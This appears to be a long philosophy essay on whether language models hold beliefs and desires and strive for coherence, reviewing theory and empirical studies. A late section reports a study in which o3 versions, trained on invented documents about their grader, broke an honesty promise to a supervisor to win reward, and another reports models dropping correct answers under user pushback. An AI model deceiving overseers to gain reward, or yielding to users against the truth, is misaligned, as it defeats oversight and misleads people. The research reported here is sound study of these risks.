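Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues in "No Norm Needed" (2006) that the aim of belief is one that believers really have. On his account, a woman who asks herself whether to believe that her cough is serious thereby aims to believe it only if it is true. This explains why she can't treat the pleasantness of an answer as a reason to accept it while she is asking the question. Velleman's regulation does not explain this easily. People often believe what they hope, so the regulation that belief requires must be fairly weak, and weak regulation would allow her to treat pleasantness as a reason.

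If Steglich-Petersen is right, striving for truth is a conative state, at least when people deliberate about what to believe. But most beliefs arise without deliberation. He counts these as beliefs because the processes that produce them tend to serve the same aim, which is close to Velleman's view. On either account, a dog that never asks itself what to believe could still have beliefs, if its mind corrects them. So even Steglich-Petersen's account gives little support to the claim that to strive is always to want something.

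Queloz compares his definition to Daniel Dennett's "Intentional Systems Theory" (2009), which Queloz describes as using talk of goals to predict behaviour without attributing desires. The comparison is misleading, because Dennett does attribute desires. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that Dennett's method requires an interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires together, since how people act on a belief depends on what they want. Dennett denies only that these states must be conscious or that the system must store each one separately.

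Frankish tried the method on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. The chatbot said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and when Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. An observer could have predicted the second answer by supposing that the chatbot believed Balzac married in Berdychiv and wanted to answer correctly. The belief alone would not have been enough to predict the answer, since a chatbot that had the same belief but wanted to mislead Frankish would have said yes.

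Dennett also tells interpreters not to attribute richer attitudes than they need for prediction. An interpreter who attributes to the chatbot a desire to answer correctly can already predict that it will avoid contradicting itself about Balzac, and so has no reason to add a desire for coherence. Dennett's theory therefore supports the claim that beliefs and desires occur together, but counts against the claim that striving is itself a desire. Queloz would do better to appeal to what Dennett calls the design stance, from which an observer predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, people can predict that a spellchecker will mark a misspelled word without needing to suppose that it wants anything.

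### How belief and desire produce action

Goldstein objects that without desires there would be no beliefs to make coherent. On his account, a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to determine how attractive each possible action is. He thinks desires play no part in how a language model gets from what it represents to what it writes, because its internal states determine how likely each word is to come next and the program chooses a word on that basis.

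One might reply that the probabilities show how much the model favours each word. Goldstein answers that probabilities and values combine in different ways. Imagine a man who thinks there is a 30% chance that his sister will visit on Saturday and a 10% chance that his boss will, but no chance that both will. On some scale, a visit from his sister is worth 8 to him and one from his boss is worth −4. The chance that one of them will visit is the sum, 40%. The value to him of learning that one of them will visit is the weighted average:

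(.3 × 8 + .1 × (−4)) / .4 = 5.

Including the boss raises the probability from 30% to 40% but lowers the value from 8 to 5, so word probabilities can't simply be a measure of desire.

This shows that desires are not the last step before a word appears, but they might still come earlier. The last step before a person speaks is not a desire either, but a nerve signal to the mouth. Goldstein concedes that a network could in principle develop something like beliefs and desires in its deeper layers and use them to set the word probabilities, so he calls the objection "instructive but not definitive in principle". He relies more on his argument that the resulting answers would still be incoherent. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they infer that a model only predicts words because developers first trained it to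 predict them.

If Goldstein is right about belief, his argument supports only the claim that a system can't have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. A flight computer that compares airspeed readings would still strive for coherence in Queloz's sense, despite having neither. Queloz can accept this because he claims only that striving is necessary for thought.

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) challenges any theory that defines belief by its role in action. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, and may hope for sun, but they can't act and aren't even disposed to. If such creatures are possible, a belief need not contribute to action.

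Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires, so they are not a counterexample to the claim that beliefs and desires always occur together. To test that claim, we have to imagine instead a watcher who doesn't care what the weather is like. She sees dark clouds and expects rain. When the clouds pass, she stops expecting it. She seems to have believed it would rain, although she wanted nothing and could do nothing.

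A defender of Goldstein could ask what makes the altered watcher's state a belief rather than a daydream about rain. The best answer is that she gives it up when the sky clears, whereas a daydream could continue in sunshine. Velleman would distinguish them the same way. He argues that motivation can't distinguish belief from imagination, because imagining something can also lead people to act. A child pretending to be an elephant may "drink" from a bucket through an imaginary trunk. So if the altered watcher is possible, her readiness to revise makes her state a belief, a role Goldstein gives to desire, and the striving view explains her case better than his does.

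But the example is weak evidence about language models. Strawson's creatures are conscious, and readers may credit them with beliefs mainly because they imagine what it is like to watch the clouds. An interpretationist, who ties attitudes to behaviour, would doubt that the story makes sense, since no observer could tell what a Weather Watcher thinks. Someone who accepts the story because of the watcher's experience can't use it to show that a system without experience could have beliefs but no desires.

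### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed this complaint into a theory of what it takes to think about objects, mainly in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). Suppose, for example, that a chess player glances at the board and seems to see two white kings, which the rules make impossible. If she is committed to playing chess, she can't ignore this. She looks again, in case one of the pieces is a queen. If she still sees two kings, she may wonder whether she can tell the pieces of this set apart. If nothing resolves the problem, she has to admit that whatever is on the board is not a game of chess.

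Haugeland thinks that the observations of both scientists and ordinary perceivers are about objects only because the observers refuse to tolerate combinations that those objects rule out. This resembles the argument about the stick in the pond, but Haugeland adds that refusing to tolerate something takes commitment. By commitment he means something like a way of living, not a desire for some particular outcome. A committed person holds to certain standards and is prepared to give up a whole practice if it keeps failing to meet them.

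Brian Cantwell Smith applies the idea to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a system to care about the difference between its representations and the world and to give priority to the world when they disagree. He thinks AI systems only reckon. On his view, when a flight computer discards a faulty reading, the engineers and passengers care about the aircraft's real speed, but the computer does not.

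Haugeland and Smith make a version of the claim that striving requires something like desire, and they identify a gap in Queloz's definition. A system can remove conflicts between its statements without regard for what the statements are about. A chatbot that always kept the shorter of two conflicting answers would become more consistent but no more likely to be right. The chess player, by contrast, treats the conflict as a sign that she has got something wrong and looks at the board again.

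Caring may not be the only way to fill the gap. The definition could also require a system to respond to conflicts by looking for further evidence, resolve them according to that evidence, and check its own methods when conflicts keep recurring. These are all dispositions that a researcher could test for. Haugeland might reply that a system could have all of them and still have nothing at stake. But he would then need to explain why a system must have something at stake to think about the board, and not just to take chess seriously.

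Some neurological patients make this harder to explain. After damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, some people sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds are empty. Yet many respond normally when someone asks them a question or sets them a problem. They seem to care about very little, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs, or that they could notice two white kings on a chessboard. These cases don't refute Haugeland, who can say that commitment is not a feeling and that the patients acquired their standards over years of ordinary life. But if someone can keep a commitment while almost entirely indifferent, commitment begins to look like the kind of disposition Queloz describes.

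### The needs of living things

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to the idea that a machine has a purpose because it corrects its errors. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), he replied to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that a target-seeking torpedo serves a purpose without having one. The people who launched it want to hit the ship, but the torpedo would be no worse off if it missed. An animal has to keep taking in food and replacing its own material to exist, and Jonas thought that this need is what makes anything matter to a living thing.

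Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive, have built on Jonas's idea. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual, be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate those interactions by norms that come from its own activity. A bacterium that swims toward sugar has such a norm, because it would fall apart without sugar.

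A language model meets these conditions poorly. Developers and data centres keep it in existence, and its conversations usually leave its weights unchanged. Contradictions don't harm it, and if it tends to correct them, that is because its developers trained it to. An enactivist can therefore say that the model serves its developers' purpose of producing coherent text, much as the torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but doesn't strive for anything itself.

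Enactivists claim that striving presupposes a need, but even this doesn't make striving depend on desires in the ordinary sense. A bacterium needs sugar but has no attitude toward the claim that there is sugar nearby. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in "Why Hunger is not a Desire" (2017), according to the abstract on PhilPeople, that basic drives such as hunger differ sharply from desires. The enactivists' claim avoids the circle that arises if striving presupposes a propositional attitude.

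The argument is weakest in moving from staying alive to caring about coherence. An organism needs to avoid errors that would kill it, but it can survive with any number of harmless conflicts among its states. People also go on correcting their beliefs when survival is no longer the aim. A hunger striker who is prepared to die will still want to know whether the newspaper reported the demands accurately. Enactivists usually answer that people maintain their habits and social roles as well as their bodies, and that these have norms of their own. But if habits can be a source of norms, it is no longer obvious that whatever has them must be alive.

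*Desire homuncularism*, which develops a late change in Dennett's views, accepts this consequence. It suggests that minds may require the caring found throughout the parts of living systems, rather than goals a designer imposes from above. But it defines this requirement by function, so a machine with the right organization could meet it. Present language models probably lack that organization, but on this view that isn't simply because they aren't alive.

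### Intentions behind words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only a speaker's intentions can determine what an ambiguous word means. Suppose a chatbot writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and later "There is no bat in the window". These sentences conflict if "bat" means the animal both times, but not if the first is about the animal and the second about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. In their view, a speaker who expresses a claim needs some beliefs about what the words mean and some desire or intention to express that claim. They conclude that language models lack such attitudes and that the models' outputs therefore mean nothing.

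If this is right, a chatbot can't contradict itself or strive to remove contradictions from what it writes. So its striving would presuppose a conative state after all, namely the intention to say one thing rather than another. But it would not presuppose a desire for coherence, and the intention could be very modest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a conscious decision. If a speaker uses the word "bat" because they are thinking of the animal, Hattiangadi and Schoubye count that as an implicit intention.

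Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have even what they call implicit intentions. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. That is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, the network then uses the surrounding text to adjust each token's numbers at every layer, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If that difference explains what the model goes on to write, it comes close to an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model has information only about tokens, not about bats. This objection is more serious, but it concerns reference to the world and would apply equally to a model that had desires.

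### When one attitude brings the rest

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reason in the opposite direction from Goldstein. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understood and answered a question about the capital of France. They then argue that answering a question requires a whole network of other attitudes, because answering is an intentional act that involves beliefs about the subject and about what was asked, and an aim that the answer serves. They conclude that ChatGPT has all of these attitudes, including desires.

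Both sides can agree that anything with beliefs has desires. Goldstein finds no desires in the model's workings and infers that it has no beliefs, while Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it has both. Which inference to accept depends on whether we are more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that desires play no part in producing its words. The second claim is not very secure, since Goldstein himself allows that a network could contain desires at a deeper level.

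The first claim may not be secure either. People say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, and that a cash machine asks for a code, without thinking that either has intentions. If "answer" has this undemanding sense when people apply it to ChatGPT, nothing follows about the rest of the network. If it has the full sense, simple observation can no longer settle whether ChatGPT answers questions. Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending. They note, for instance, that speakers take back a loose remark when pressed. A speaker who says that it is three o'clock will readily admit it is really two minutes to, but many users will insist that ChatGPT really did understand the question. This is good evidence about what users mean, but they could mean it literally and be wrong.

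If Cappelen and Dever are right, striving for coherence doesn't presuppose desires, but any system that has beliefs will also have desires. These are ordinary desires, such as wanting to give the user a correct answer, and their argument doesn't require a system to want coherence.

### What a desire takes

Whether every believer has desires depends partly on how much a desire involves. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin starts with agency, which he thinks requires sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning how they contribute to later success. A spam filter sorts each message without learning what its decision leads to. A program that learns a board game by reinforcement may learn to give up a piece because doing so helps it win twenty moves later. Butlin counts the game-playing program as an agent, but not the filter.

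*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, reports how Butlin applies this test to language models. A chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case. A chatbot also trained on human preferences qualifies, but only with reservations, because that training usually rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. Systems that store memories and evaluate their own attempts qualify more clearly.

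Butlin thinks desire requires more than agency, and the slides illustrate why with an example from Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He sees nothing good in doing this and doesn't want to hear music or news. The state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. It combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it seems closer to a compulsion than to a desire. A system with only a disposition to remove contradictions would resemble Radioman, which is a further reason to deny that striving in Queloz's sense is a desire.

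Butlin adds two conditions to exclude such cases. A system must use its goals in practical reasoning, and it must acquire and modify them through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, frustration is one such process. A man who wants both to live by the sea and to stay near his family in the mountains will be frustrated repeatedly, and one of the desires may fade.

Under the second condition, desires require something like striving for coherence, though among goals rather than beliefs. This reverses the supposed order of dependence, in which striving for coherence requires desires. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents. At a buffet, Shea wants to eat a great deal and also wants his friends' respect. If he favoured food at one moment and respect at the next, with no stable way of weighing them, he would keep undoing his own efforts.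 He thinks the need for mechanisms that prevent this grows as agents become more complex. Views like Dennett's, on which attitudes depend on behaviour, already build in some coherence. Shea says that philosophers who instead treat goals as real states inside a system have to add it as a separate requirement.

Butlin's conditions also allow a system to have beliefs without desires. The slides describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers built a small virtual town with 25 characters and used a language model to decide what each character did next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and gathered suggestions. The program periodically prompted the model to draw general conclusions from a character's recent memories, and stored those conclusions for later use. But this reflection never changed the goals, which the designers had written, so by Butlin's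 standard the characters had no desires.

A character might remember seeing Maria both at the café and at home at the same hour, then drop one of these memories after reflecting on them. It would be striving for coherence among its memories, while its goals stayed as the designers had written them. If a fixed goal is enough to give its memories a role in guiding action, Goldstein's condition would not rule them out as beliefs. The claim that believers always have desires would then be true only in the undemanding sense in which a chess program wants to capture its opponent's queen.

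## What tests of current models show about coherence and self-correction

Applying the achievement view to a language model requires knowing how well its answers fit together when nobody intervenes, and applying the striving view also requires knowing what the model does about the conflicts that remain. Researchers have measured coherence more often than self-correction, and on newer models. Most of the results on self-correction come from 2024 and 2025 models, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

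### Consistency across repeated and reworded questions

The best models now answer nearly all easy questions correctly, but not consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a group counted only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. One weaker model got at least one answer right in nearly every group but was consistently right in fewer than a fifth of them.

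Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each try right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, the chance that it gets four tries right in a row is

.97⁴ ≈ .89.

A low rate of scattered mistakes can therefore explain much of the drop in the best models, and defenders of the achievement view already allow for slips like the lemonade seller's. The weaker model's inconsistency is harder to explain as slips, since its answers to most groups changed between tries or wordings.

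The test also exaggerates how inconsistent models are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs may have misperceived them rather than held conflicting beliefs about them. The scoring also requires correct answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail.

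### Probabilities for a claim and its opposite

Asking a model about both a claim and its opposite tests whether its probabilities describe the claim or only the sentence it was given. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked for the two probabilities separately. They should add up to one. In a simulation in which agents exchange opinions, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, added up to 1.18 on average. All three of the small models they tested failed on 24 puzzles with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that must be either red or blue. The error was two to ten times as large as the change from rewording a sentence without altering its meaning.

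Imel and Qi also tried repairing the answers. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of .65 and "blue" .53. Averaging the first number with one minus the second gives

(.65 + (1 − .53)) / 2 = .56,

and the same method gives .44 for "blue". The new numbers are consistent, but a calculation outside the model made them so. For two of the three models, the final results were no more accurate than those from the better of the two original wordings. A model that answered "50%" to every question would also be perfectly consistent, so passing this test shows little unless the answers are informative as well.

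Stronger models do better on a related test. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out that an agent's belief should summarize everything it knows about the matter. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of having a disease that only one of them has. If it recommends treatment more often for the patient who is ill, it is using information that its stated probability leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting conditions of this kind in simple decision tasks, and he thinks it is useful to describe them as having beliefs in those tasks. He expects that description to be harder to sustain in more complicated settings.

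### Preferences that form a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They looked for circular preferences. Random choices would produce a circle in one out of four triples of outcomes, because two of the eight possible results of three choices are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. Goldstein showed that uncertainty can produce circular preferences, but it seldom did in these models.

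The method favours that result in one respect. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which is a sensible way to remove the effect of position. But a model that always picked the first option would then seem indifferent between all the outcomes, even though its choices depended entirely on their order. The models also had to reply with only "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that two outcomes were equally good.

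In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Goldstein, made choices matter more by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −.67. Without six models that strongly favoured an option based on its position, the correlation was −.60. For tasks from various occupations, the correlation fell to −.25 once models with a strong position bias were left out, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 that remained.

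Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but the cause matters for judging whether the model has preferences. The rule "pick the first option" explains a biased model's choices better than any set of preferences does, so by Dennett's test those choices are not evidence of either coherent or incoherent preferences.

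Models appear less coherent when researchers ask about the same preferences in different ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, flats and hotel rooms. They then asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another. If a model's answers to the first question value the morning flight at 300 dollars and the evening one at 250, its answer to the second should imply that the morning flight is worth 50 dollars more. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements between the two kinds of answer, even after averaging over repeated calls, and no single set of values could reproduce both.

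People make a similar mistake. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a big prize, and then put a higher price on the second bet. So the models' failure doesn't distinguish them from people, who do have beliefs. It does show that a consistent ranking obtained with one kind of question may not hold for another. The models were judging someone else's preferences, and their own might be more or less consistent.

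### Preferences that change little else

Davidson's requirement covers actions as well as rankings. If a woman prefers one outcome to another, her preference should show in what she does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this link in seven models. A single ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

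The prize made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote. Language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake, and they preferred the entry written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time. The models could do better, since adding a plain appeal to try hard produced entries that won 76.8% of comparisons with those from the same prompt without it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

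A conscientious translator may also work equally well whichever charity benefits. But when the prize would fund something harmful, the entries were worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated prize. So what a model seems to value can affect its work, at least where developers have probably trained it to avoid harm. In a different kind of test, Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred preferences from models' choices under uncertainty (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026). The inferred preferences predicted later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

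In these studies, models only partly meet the achievement view's standard of coherence. Capable models are very coherent within one kind of question and less coherent across kinds. The link between what they say they prefer and what they do is weaker still, and that link matters most if a state counts as a preference partly because of how it relates to other attitudes.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

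Inconsistent answers could come from a consistent inner state that the model expresses badly. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief:

- *Accuracy.* The states should generally be true, as far as the model is in a position to know.
- *Coherence.* They should fit together, so that a model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as true.
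- *Uniformity.* The same method should find them in different domains, such as geography and medicine.
- *Use.* The model should rely on them to produce its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. Millière and Buckner report that these probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned something merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

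Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found that models track truth along two directions in their internal activity. One separates true from false statements of every kind. The other does too, but it reverses when the statement contains a negation. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens if a probe adds the two together.

| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Sum |
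|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

If a probe is trained on only the first two statements, training does not push it to separate the directions. Classifying positive sums as true gives the right answer for both statements but the wrong answer for both negations. A probe that uses only the first direction gets all four right, and according to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, that direction also works for new topics.

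The old failure came from the probe, so it is poor evidence that the models contradicted themselves. The success of newer probes is also limited evidence for belief, since it supports only accuracy, uniformity, and the small part of coherence that concerns negation. A probe for truth may instead detect whether experts widely believe a statement, since the two nearly always coincide. Testing common false claims, such as the one about the Great Wall, would help rule out popularity, but expert opinion would remain hard to separate from truth. Whether models use these states widely enough is still in dispute.

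The four standards suit the achievement view better than the striving view because they describe states that already fit together. Someone who accepts the striving view would also want a test in which researchers put a conflict in the model's context and check whether its internal marking of one claim changes as a result.

### Mistakes that models find for themselves

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. They asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. After two rounds of review, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89%.

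Reasoning models have since made that result outdated. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required format. DeepSeek did not show the model how to check its work. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning traces and began to stop mid-derivation, go back and try other methods. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

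Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues investigated where this habit comes from, using a game in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 23 from 3, 4, 5 and 6 with 4 × 5 + 6 − 3. The researchers gave two models of the same size the same training by reward. The Qwen model, which had already tended to check its steps and backtrack before training, improved far more than the Llama model. The researchers then gave the Llama model practice examples that contained checking and backtracking, and it caught up. It did about as well when the examples showed these habits but ended in wrong answers.

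This finding fits the striving view's distinction between correcting mistakes and being correct. The Llama model benefited from examples that, like the child's chess games, were full of mistakes and attempts to correct them. But words such as "wait" in a reasoning trace are weak evidence of correction. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that some models produced such words before any training by reward, and that answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

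A model may also fail to correct its own mistakes even when it can correct the same mistakes in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in text that appeared to be the model's own. The 14 models he tested, most of which didn't write out long reasoning, were much worse at correcting the errors that seemed to be their own. Tsui calls this a "blind spot" and puts it at 64.5% on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

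"Wait" contains no information about what went wrong, so the models must already have been able to find the error but tended not to look for it. Tsui suggests that the sample conversations used in training seldom show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On Queloz's definition, a model that corrects itself when prompted this way has something close to the required disposition, because a trivial prompt triggers it. It is doubtful that the disposition is robust, since most users would not know when to say "wait".

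### Recognizing a conflict and treating it as one's own

Most of these errors are mistakes in working out a problem. Contradictions between whole statements need separate tests. In an early study from 2023, Niels Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions of various subjects and then alternative versions of individual sentences. About 18% of the sentences contradicted their alternatives. When given such pairs, ChatGPT identified the contradictions fairly well, scoring about 80% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

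A subtler conflict can arise between what someone says and what they believe. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 such sentences, attributed to a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models judged them to make less sense than ordinary sentences but more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. They also accepted a sentence much more readily when Robin read its first half aloud from a worksheet and then added the second half as her own comment.

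The models therefore weren't reacting to the words alone. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models were thinking about Robin. In one scenario, every inspection shows that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin remains convinced that it isn't. When asked what she could say, the models answered that she could say only that the walkway is unsafe. When asked who might say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is", they included someone in the same position as Robin. Their answers to the two kinds of question didn't match, and letting them reason for longer made such mismatches more frequent. The models mentioned Moore in many of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that they had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

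A philosophy student would also think of Moore, so that detail proves little. The mismatch matters more because it suggests that a model can recognize a conflict in a sentence without using the same standard to decide what a speaker may say. The striving view depends on whether a model would notice the conflict if it had made the assertion itself, which the experiment doesn't test.

### Objections without good reasons

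In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues tried to distinguish correction from agreement. They asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers, whether right or wrong. The models changed their answers in 58% of all cases, going from wrong to right in about 44% and from right to wrong in about 15%.

Changes for the better outnumber changes for the worse by three to one, but this is not yet evidence of good judgment, because both figures are shares of all cases and so depend partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Comparing justified with unjustified revision requires separate revision rates for initially wrong and initially right answers.

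The models were most likely to give up a right answer when the user backed the objection with a citation. This is a failure, since the citation supported a false claim. But it is also some sign of sensitivity to reasons, because a person who couldn't check a convincing reference might give way to it too. A bare "I don't think so" is a better test of whether a model is merely agreeing with the user.

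Models can be too reluctant to change their answers and also too easily swayed by disagreement. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were less likely to change an answer when they could see they had given it, even though this added no evidence. The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers relative to advice that agreed. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the reluctance to a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. If they are right, the models have a disposition toward consistency that would help them meet Queloz's condition about producing consistent outputs but make them worse at correcting those outputs.

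### Dissonance in GPT-4o

Psychologists have studied how people protect consistency at the expense of accuracy. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got twenty did. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with what one has done. In his account, one dollar, unlike twenty, was too little to justify the lie, so the students who got it reduced the conflict by changing their opinion of the tasks.

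Later experiments varied choice instead of money. People wrote an essay against their own views, and those who felt free to refuse seemed to change their minds more than those who had to write it. In 2025, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *PNAS*. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings moved toward the position in the essay, and moved further when the prompt presented the choice of essay as GPT-4o's own.

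This looks like striving for coherence, since the model brought its rating into line with its essay. However, it learned nothing new about Putin by writing the essay. If it revised an opinion, it did so to match its own words, and the new opinion was no better supported than the old one.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the essay was still in the model's context, and language models tend to continue a text in the direction it has taken. This explains why the ratings moved, but it does not easily explain why they moved further after a free choice, because conversations in both groups contained an essay. The model may have learned the effect of choice from its training data, since psychology textbooks have described it for decades.

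In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published an attempt to repeat the human experiment with almost 5,000 people in 39 laboratories, and the results give that explanation some support. Writing against their own view changed people's attitudes more than writing about something neutral did, but whether they felt free to refuse made no significant difference. GPT-4o thus showed the textbook effect more clearly than people did. We would expect this from a system that had learned the textbook account, although the human effect may also be real and depend on conditions that the 39 laboratories did not create.

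### Whether correction serves coherence or a grader

Developers often train reasoning models with a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. One such model, R1-Zero, learned to backtrack because doing so led to higher scores. A model trained this way might correct a contradiction because it has a general disposition to do so, or because it expects a higher score. Its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as graders reward consistency.

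Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell such motives apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

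| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, such as users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The results cover programming tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

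The study did not test self-correction, but it shows why good corrections in an ordinary test are ambiguous. A model might repair contradictions only when it believes a grader is watching for them, and never for a user who prefers a confident answer to a consistent one. Its disposition would then not be robust in the way Queloz requires.

The same result counts against the view that such models have no attitudes. The late version learned a false claim about its grader from documents that did not describe how AI models behave, and then acted in a way that would make sense if the claim were true. The most natural explanation is that it believed the claim and aimed for a high score. A model could therefore act on a coherent combination of belief and goal without any independent concern for consistency in what it says.

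### An experiment to separate the two views

Existing tests can't distinguish between the achievement view and the striving view, because the most consistent models also tend to be the best at correcting themselves. An experiment would have to separate the two abilities. Researchers could do this with two copies of the same open model, using an invented island as the test subject matter so that nothing the models had read would interfere.

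The first copy would learn about the island from documents that agree with one another about its ferries, tides, prices and laws. The researchers would then train it on other subjects to stick to its earlier answers and ignore conflicts. The second copy would learn from documents that contradict one another on most of these points. The researchers would train it, again on other subjects, to compare conflicting claims, look for evidence and keep the better-supported one. The first copy would have coherent answers but no tendency to correct inconsistencies, while the second would have that tendency but few coherent answers.

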